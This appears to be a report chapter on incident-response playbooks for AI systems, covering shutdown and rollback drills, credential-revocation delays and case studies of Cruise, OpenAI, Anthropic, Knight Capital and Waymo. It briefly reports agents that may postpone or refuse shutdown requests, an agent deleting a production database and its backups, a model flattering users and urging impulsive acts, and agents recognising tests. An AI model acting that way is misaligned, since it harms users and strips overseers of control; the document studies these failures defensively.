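A shutdown drill tests the person as well as the switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes stops that fail because the person best placed to act has none of the required permissions. It also describes stops that are available and mandatory but that nobody uses, as when a pilot continues an unstable approach instead of going around. A drill will miss this second problem if the organiser tells the engineer to shut down the agent, so it is better to show the engineer the symptoms and wait to see whether they shut it down.

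*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes tests in which researchers insert a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent at work, then note whether the agent stops, postpones, refuses or asks for proof that the request is genuine. The results are useful, but a playbook shouldn't depend on the agent's agreement, so the drill should cut off the agent's access from outside, in the middle of a task and without asking it.

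*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a test for this in which someone withdraws permission while an email is being sent. The system passes only if nothing takes effect after the withdrawal, and the tester also reports the delay. For the support agent, the organisers could queue 50 dummy changes just before the engineer acts and count how many go through.

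In a rollback drill, engineers restore the previous release's model, prompt, tools, memory and index in a copy of the system. They measure the time from the order to roll back until the last test passes. The person who built the release should not take part, for the same reason that Google excludes its experts. The drill may fail at the first step, for example because the old prompt is stored somewhere that is also down. One Google drill took the company's main source code servers offline and revealed that several critical functions depended on them and had no copy elsewhere.

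The engineers should then practise moving to a newer release again, since the old one is only a temporary fix. Nobody seems to have published timings for rolling back a complete AI system, so each team has to measure its own.

### The support-agent playbook, tested both ways

Suppose a team first talks through the playbook for the support agent. The on-call engineer says they would take a screenshot, disable both of the agent's credentials and check the log, all within the ten minutes allowed. Everyone agrees, and the revocation step passes. By this account, the wrong changes would stop after 27 minutes, with 1,080 records affected.

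A week later the team runs the same scenario with a test agent that makes 40 changes a minute to dummy records. The engineer disables both credentials in ten minutes, and the screen shows them as disabled. But the records system has cached its approval of one of them, so it relies on an earlier check instead of making a new one. It keeps accepting changes for another 15 minutes, which adds 600 changes for a total of 1,680.

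This drill is invented, but the delay is realistic. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials in which researchers at Aikido, a security company, deleted a key and kept sending requests with it. The key worked for another 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google's screen showed that it could no longer be used. Google at first declined to change this but reopened the report as an urgent bug in May 2026, so the delay may be shorter now. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens last one hour. Microsoft can notify some services, including Outlook and Teams, sooner when someone loses access, but even this can take up to 15 minutes.

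The playbook's fallback is to make the records read-only for all software at minute six of the revocation step. If the engineer had used it and it had worked at once, the changes would have stopped after 23 minutes, with 920 made. The live drill therefore also tests whether the engineer checks the log or trusts the reassuring message on the screen.

A working playbook needs clear roles, escalation that reaches someone, steps people can carry out, usable messages, and recovery. The team learns different things about each of these from the two tests.

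| Criterion | What the discussion reveals | What the live drill reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Everyone names the support engineer as the person who revokes | The engineer acts without asking, but a colleague who doesn't know this starts the same step |
| Escalation | The group knows that the deputy's turn comes after three minutes | The page reaches the engineer in time, but the deputy's number is out of date |
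| Executable steps | The wording is clear and the engineer has the right account | The account works, but changes continue for 15 minutes after revocation |
| Messages | The lawyer objects to a sentence, and the group settles who approves the statement | The test customer receives the statement on time, but nobody learns how real customers would react |
| Recovery | The records manager agrees to the pass mark for returning to service | The script corrects 1,650 of the 1,680 dummy records, and staff have to sort out the other 30 |

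The discussion worked better for the messages, and it was the only test in which the lawyer's objection came up. But it led to the wrong answer on the executable steps.

The team could now fix the step by switching to a type of credential that stops working sooner after deletion. In Aikido's tests, Google's service account keys stopped working about five seconds after deletion, which would allow about three more changes instead of 600. The team could also have the engineer block the agent in the records system before revoking the credentials. If blocking takes one minute, the changes would stop after 18 minutes, for a total of 720.

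The playbook's two-minute check may also be unreliable. In Aikido's trials, the share of requests that succeeded one minute after deletion ranged from 5% to 79%. Suppose the records system still accepts 5% of the agent's attempts, at random. If the agent makes 40 attempts a minute, there is about a 2% chance that they all fail during the check. If the company had sensibly capped the agent at five changes a minute, that chance would be 60%, and the engineer would often declare success too early. A slower agent needs a longer check, or a test request sent by the engineer.

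### How little a few passes prove

After the repair, the team repeats the drill and it goes well. One pass shows that the step can work, but not how often it will. As with test runs of a repaired system, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is now the fraction of drills in which the step fails. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with *n* clean drills, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

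*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A team that drills every quarter needs five years to reach 20 clean drills. Even then, the step being drilled could have a failure rate of about one in seven.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and alike, which is unlikely to hold. If the same engineer does all 20 on Tuesday afternoons, the result applies mainly to that engineer at that time of the week. Over five years, the agent will also have changed so much that the early drills tested a different system.

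Large experiments have the same problem. Xu's design blocked all 100 unauthorised actions it faced, which would put the failure rate below 3% if the trials were independent. But they reused six cases, and counting only the cases raises the upper bound to 39%. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, because a fixed rule should treat similar requests alike. Still, Xu rightly warns against counting hundreds of repeated trials as hundreds of cases.

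A script can automate some of these drills. If it revokes a test agent's credential once a day and measures the delay, it will produce 20 results in under three weeks. It should vary the time of day and the load so that it doesn't test only easy conditions. It can't test whether a tired person answers the phone. For the human steps, the team should record times as well as passes. If the engineer finishes in four minutes, then six, then nine and a half, all three drills pass a ten-minute limit, but the team has good reason to worry that the fourth will exceed it.

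A failed drill is more useful than any of these passes, because the team can learn from a single failure that it should fix the cached credential.

### Risk, blind spots and partial answers

Live drills can harm the people they are meant to protect. Google's drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue, even with experts monitoring them from a command centre. Krishnan recommends that every test be reviewed by specialists from several teams and have a plan for reversing it. Google also exempts any service that its engineers already know would fail, since breaking it would teach them nothing, but engineers cannot claim in advance that a service would pass.

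Live experiments are harder with AI agents because an agent's mistakes can affect people outside the company even after the experiment ends. When Netflix stops an experiment, the viewer can press play again, but a company can't as easily undo a wrong diagnosis or a rejected loan application. Experiments on real cases are hard to justify for an agent that does such work unless a person checks every output.

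People also have to choose the faults, and they tend to choose ones they have already thought of. Averages can hide the faults they haven't thought of. Netflix's engineers found that if a fault stopped every television of one unusual brand, the total number of viewers would barely change. Similarly, a support agent could be failing every customer who writes in Welsh while its overall score looks normal.

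Drills are a poor test of judgement about legal matters and public communication. The team can time how long a statement takes to reach a test customer, but it doesn't face questions from a real regulator or anger from real customers. Drills also can't replace tabletops for events that nobody can stage, such as a thief publishing the model's weights.

A staging copy removes much of the risk to users. Engineers can corrupt its memory, feed it false data and let the agent wreck its records. But a copy is never identical to the live system. Krishnan warns that its settings may differ. An AI agent may also recognise the copy as a test. Netflix's engineers wanted to experiment in production even where a complete copy was possible. Many others are apparently less keen. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a literature review, found fewer sources on running experiments in production than on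 most of chaos engineering's other principles.

The copy must also have its own credentials and no route to the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment when it deleted the production database. A sensible compromise is to try each fault in the copy first, then repeat the safest ones on a small part of the live service using dummy accounts.

Game days include the people whom automated experiments leave out. *Engineering chaos*, a guide from the digital services company Ad Hoc, says that one group should cause the faults and another respond. The organisers should warn the help desk and anyone else using the same environment, and give the responders a separate support number so that practice calls don't block real ones. The guide suggests starting with a single fault that has a single effect before moving on to failures that spread. An outside mediator then leads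 a review that looks for causes without assigning blame.

Warning everyone about a game day makes it safer but less realistic, because people who know that something will break at two o'clock will already be at their desks. Organisers can keep some of the surprise by announcing the week but not the hour, and by telling only the help desk and the person who can stop the exercise what the fault will be. They can also send home the engineer everyone relies on, much as a tabletop facilitator would.

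## Records of real AI incidents

Records of real incidents cover things that even a good drill leaves out, but the organisation whose system went wrong usually writes them.

### What organisations do in public

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026, first released in March), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues classified how organisations and authorities respond to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases, the AI Incident Database (1,200), AIAAIC (1,478) and the OECD's monitor (7,027), and used one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read the articles and listed what people had done in response. It found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting error removed nine more. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response, for a total of 23,994 labels.

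Investigating the incident was the most common label, with 2,250 entries. The table shows how often some kinds of response appeared, as a range across the three databases. An entry can count in several rows.

| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
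| Compensation, settlements or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denying or avoiding responsibility | 3–4% |

Probably fewer than three quarters of organisations left the system running, because journalists hear about lawsuits and fines much more often than about an engineer switching off a feature. In all three databases, the article was the first one linked to the incident, and early articles often miss what the organisation did later. The figure for denial is probably too low, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

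The labels also don't distinguish promises from actions. The news site CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. A January news report of that promise would have counted as a response.

The labels are fairly rough, because even careful people often disagreed on them. Two people labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's answers. Of all the labels that either person used, they agreed on 66%. The model's overlap with each of them was 76% and 81%, so it was about as consistent as a careful person. Some incidents also appear in more than one database, and nobody removed the duplicates.

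For someone writing a playbook, the main problem is that the study has no timings and doesn't measure whether any response worked, as Popchanovska and colleagues point out. It can show that investigations are common, but not how soon after an incident they started. Finding that out requires detailed records of individual incidents, and few are public.

Four incidents have records good enough to follow from the first signal to the end.

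| Incident | First signal | Containment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's collision with a pedestrian | 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023 | The regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October | Still suspended when the investigators reported in January 2024 |
| OpenAI's sycophantic update | Testers' doubts before the launch on 24 April 2025 | A change to the prompt late on 27 April | The old version was back by about 29 April |
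| Anthropic's three faults in Claude | Users' complaints in early August 2025 | Fixes and rollbacks from 2 to 12 September | Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September |
| Waymo's cars in a blackout | Dark traffic lights from noon on 20 December 2025 | Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. | Most of the service resumed the next day |

### Cruise: 200 people and nobody in charge

A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped briefly, and then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop.

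Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate how it had dealt with regulators after the incident. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes in unusual detail what went wrong in the company's response.

Paging worked at Cruise, where the response team alerted staff around the country within 20 minutes. By 11:30 p.m., the team had raised the incident to the highest severity and paged up to 200 more people. Cruise's playbook for incidents of this severity set out the incident commander's role and the phases of the response, but at least one employee told the lawyers that staff had "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". The lawyers thought other facts supported this.

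More than 200 people joined the online war room that night and the next day, but important facts spread slowly. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood showing that the car had moved. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had uploaded the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, an engineer worked out from a different source that the car had probably dragged the woman, and posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 people. Staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people.

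Later that morning, Cruise briefed the federal road safety agency and California's Department of Motor Vehicles without mentioning the dragging. Staff had planned to play the video without describing what it showed. Poor internet connections probably stopped the officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise explained what they had missed. The chief legal officer went into briefings with officials without knowing about the dragging. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Executives had paid little attention to anything except correcting reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision.

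Shortly after noon, the engineers rightly asked whether to contain the problem by grounding the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that one rare event did not justify it. This was at least a clear decision by people with authority and the facts. They had some grounds for it, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But Cruise disbanded the war room that evening, less than 24 hours after the collision. Three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles grounded Cruise's driverless cars in California anyway, accusing the company of withholding the fact that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

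Cruise's response partly met only one of the five criteria for a working playbook. That was escalation, since the pages reached people. Staff abandoned the written steps. Roles failed completely, and the lawyers concluded that "There was no captain of the ship." The messages were false or incomplete, and they probably damaged the company more than any other part of the response. For recovery, the playbook described what to do in the weeks after an incident, but the crisis team held no more meetings about the collision after the first day.

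### OpenAI: a quick patch, then a slow rollback

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. It began the release on a Thursday, finished on Friday and monitored the results for the next two days. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback to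 the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

Changing the prompt before rolling back the model was a good order of work, because the prompt change provided a quick partial fix while the full rollback took longer. A playbook for a model should probably include both, so that nobody is tempted to rush the rollback. The steps worked, and recovery succeeded because the old version was still available and still ran properly.

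Escalation failed before the launch. Testers could report doubts, but these didn't block the release, and none of the tests used to decide whether to deploy measured sycophancy. OpenAI now describes the launch as "the wrong call" and has promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

OpenAI's communication with users was mixed. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update, and the release notes included too little about it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and those who noticed the change had little information to explain it. OpenAI then explained the problem quickly, within days. But the post-mortem describes no attempt to warn people who had already acted on the model's advice. Someone who quit a job on the Saturday because ChatGPT was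 enthusiastic about the idea may never have learned that the enthusiasm was due to a fault in the model.

### Anthropic: a month of complaints

A fault that affects few people can last much longer than one that affects many. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and September 2025, while others saw nothing unusual.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. This routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some users complained, but staff had trouble telling these reports from the usual complaints. In late August, engineers accidentally introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine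 load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too. So some people had consistently bad experiences while others had no problems, and their reports contradicted each other.

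Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also hard to find. By the formula for repeated tests, an engineer would need 373 requests to have a 95% chance of hitting it once, and might then see only a slightly worse answer. Privacy rules, though worth having, limited which conversations the engineers could read and probably lengthened the investigation.

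In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for the fault that discarded words, after finding that the most likely word sometimes disappeared. The following August they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. A team might reasonably require a temporary fix to stay in place until its replacement has run without trouble for a few weeks, though some fixes can't coexist with the code that replaces them.

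Recovery went well once the engineers knew what to reverse. They rolled back the change that produced stray characters on 2 September and fixed the routing two days later. They couldn't reproduce the discarded words on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. This seems right, because the rollback had little downside and proof could have taken weeks.

The weak point was escalation from users to staff. Complaints had been arriving for weeks before anyone opened an investigation, and Anthropic admits that it had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. Its messages to users were mostly good but slightly early. On 12 September, the company wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated status updates, that it had deployed mitigations for each cause and saw no ongoing issues. According to the post-mortem, the routing fix did not finish reaching Anthropic's own platforms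 and Google's until 16 September, and it was still being rolled out on Amazon's when the post-mortem was published. A customer on Google's or Amazon's platform who read "no ongoing issues" would have stopped looking for the fault, although few customers there were affected. The fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, and on Google's it affected fewer than one in 250,000.

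### When going back makes it worse

OpenAI's caution over its rollback looks sensible compared with what happened to Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 2012. Knight's trading system was ordinary software without an AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the facts in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where incoming orders switched on an old function that nobody had used for years. The function began sending out trades without stopping. Staff guessed that the new code was the cause and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. That left the old function on all eight, where incoming orders switched it on. Knight lost more than $460 million, most of it from about 45 minutes of trading.

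The rollback was unsafe because the previous version was safe only with the kind of orders it used to receive, and the orders had changed that morning. In almost every other way it looked like a reasonable response, since the new code was the obvious suspect and most playbooks recommend going back to the last version. An AI team takes the same risk when it rolls back only part of a system.

Knight also had warnings before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

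The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 is the clearest recent case involving an agent. It removed the backups along with the database, which left very little to restore and made "restore from backup" a nearly useless playbook step.

### Waymo: a queue for human approval

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

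Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the trouble during a power cut to the requests its cars sent to staff. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had few cars. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions.

A small shortfall is enough to cause this. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total, and 25 arrive each minute. The queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next request will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, but any organisation that relies on people to approve an AI system's actions has a similar limit, and will reach it when something unusual affects every copy of the system at once.

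The official records describe the day in detail. Waymo (2026) gave its version to the California Public Utilities Commission in January. The city replied with its own version in February, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event | Whose record |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way | City |
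| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes | City |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak | City |

Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes after the surge in requests, which is slow but not terrible. But that was more than three and a half hours after firefighters had to move a car at the substation. Suspending rides didn't remove the cars already stuck, so the public's reports peaked afterwards. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, though Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as traffic. More than 96% of all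 the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Escalation was the worst failure. The city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. "They complied," the mayor said afterwards in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), while asking for a direct line. An escalation path has to work for ambulance crews as well as for the mayor.

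The line had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. As with the overloaded duty officer in Manchester, the weakness was still there about six months after people had found it.

Recovery was the strongest part of Waymo's response, since most of the service was running again the next day. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the queue of cars, but the queue of callers is a separate problem. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the San Francisco supervisors who questioned Waymo in March were not convinced that its promises were enough.

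On 4 July 2026, several Waymo cars were towed after their batteries died in heavy holiday traffic. A power cut didn't cause the problem this time, so the fix for dark traffic lights would not have helped. A bill in Congress would hold companies like Waymo accountable for their emergency hotlines and for training first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require companies to test their emergency plans with the city in tabletops and, on request, in on-road exercises.

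### Which weaknesses a rehearsal might have exposed

Nobody can rerun these incidents with a better-prepared team. The answers in this table are inferences from the records, and several could be wrong.

| Weakness | Would a tabletop have exposed it? | Would a live drill or injected fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise: nobody was in charge of what regulators heard | Probably | Probably |
| Cruise: the playbook was too laborious to follow | Probably not | Probably |
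| OpenAI: testers' doubts could not stop a launch | Probably | Possibly |
| OpenAI: a full rollback takes a day | Only if someone already knew | Yes |
| Anthropic: nobody noticed misrouted requests | Possibly | Probably |
| Anthropic: a hidden fault in the compiler | No | Probably not |
| Knight: removing the new code spread the fault | Probably not | Probably |
| PocketOS: one command could delete the backups too | Possibly | Probably |
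| Waymo: too many cars asked for help at once | Possibly | Probably, in a simulation |
| Waymo: emergency callers waited on hold | Possibly | Probably |

Tabletops work best when the weakness is that nobody has decided who is responsible for acting. For OpenAI, a facilitator could have described an update that scored well on metrics but that testers disliked, then asked who could stop it. The group might have discovered in ten minutes that nobody had clear authority to stop it. For Cruise, it would have been enough to use one inject in which an engineer posts at 3:45 a.m. that the car moved after the impact. The group would then have to decide who corrects the press statement and who makes sure that the person briefing the regulator has read the post.

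Discussing the playbook that Cruise abandoned would not have shown staff that it was too laborious, because a procedure seems manageable when people only talk about it. To find that out, they would have had to fill in its forms and call its meetings while 200 colleagues asked for news.

Waymo could easily have tested its hotline by having ten people call at the same moment, preferably on a Saturday. In a tabletop, someone would probably have said that the line was staffed around the clock, which would have sounded reassuring. The queue of cars is harder to rehearse, since a drill shouldn't involve switching off a city's traffic lights. But Waymo could have simulated confirmation requests from several hundred cars and measured how long the staff took to answer.

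Anthropic's engineers could have tested their monitoring by injecting a fault, deliberately sending 1% of a test group's requests to the wrong servers and checking whether any monitor detected the error. OpenAI could similarly have put a deliberately flattering model through its release checks, and a pass would have revealed a gap in them. These tests would probably have missed the compiler fault, because it appeared only with certain settings and came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

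A rehearsal would not have changed attitudes at Cruise either. Quinn Emanuel found an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators there. Executives who thought they owed the press nothing would probably have said so in a tabletop exercise, and their subordinates might well have agreed.

### Hindsight and self-written history

All these inferences benefit from hindsight. Once the cause is known, it is easy to design an exercise that would have found it and to forget the many others that would have seemed just as sensible at the time. A fairer test is whether anybody had raised the weakness before the incident. Waymo's hotline had failed in June. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and testers had doubts about this particular update. Knight's staff had received the emails. In those three cases, a team that chose its scenarios from recent complaints and near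 misses would have had a decent chance of picking the right one. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at Anthropic had reason to suspect the compiler fault before August.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own post-mortems, and outsiders can't check them against logs. Both companies admitted some embarrassing mistakes, but neither post-mortem records who was in charge, who was paged or how long decisions took. Even if everything in them is accurate, readers can't judge whether people kept to their assigned roles.

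Hiring outside investigators helps less than it seems to. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise on behalf of Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. They also didn't interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Their conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead may be correct, but it rests mainly on the memories and documents of the people accused.

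Waymo's blackout is the only one of the four cases where the people affected published a detailed record of their own, and it differs from Waymo's. Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency workers had to move its cars. The city had documented at least four, and believes it missed many more because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo's first public account described the backlog of requests from cars but did not mention the callers on hold. The accounts could differ without dishonesty on either side, because the company could count its cars' requests while the dispatchers could count the minutes they waited. A deployer writing a post-mortem should therefore ask the people who tried to reach it for their call logs before deciding what went wrong.
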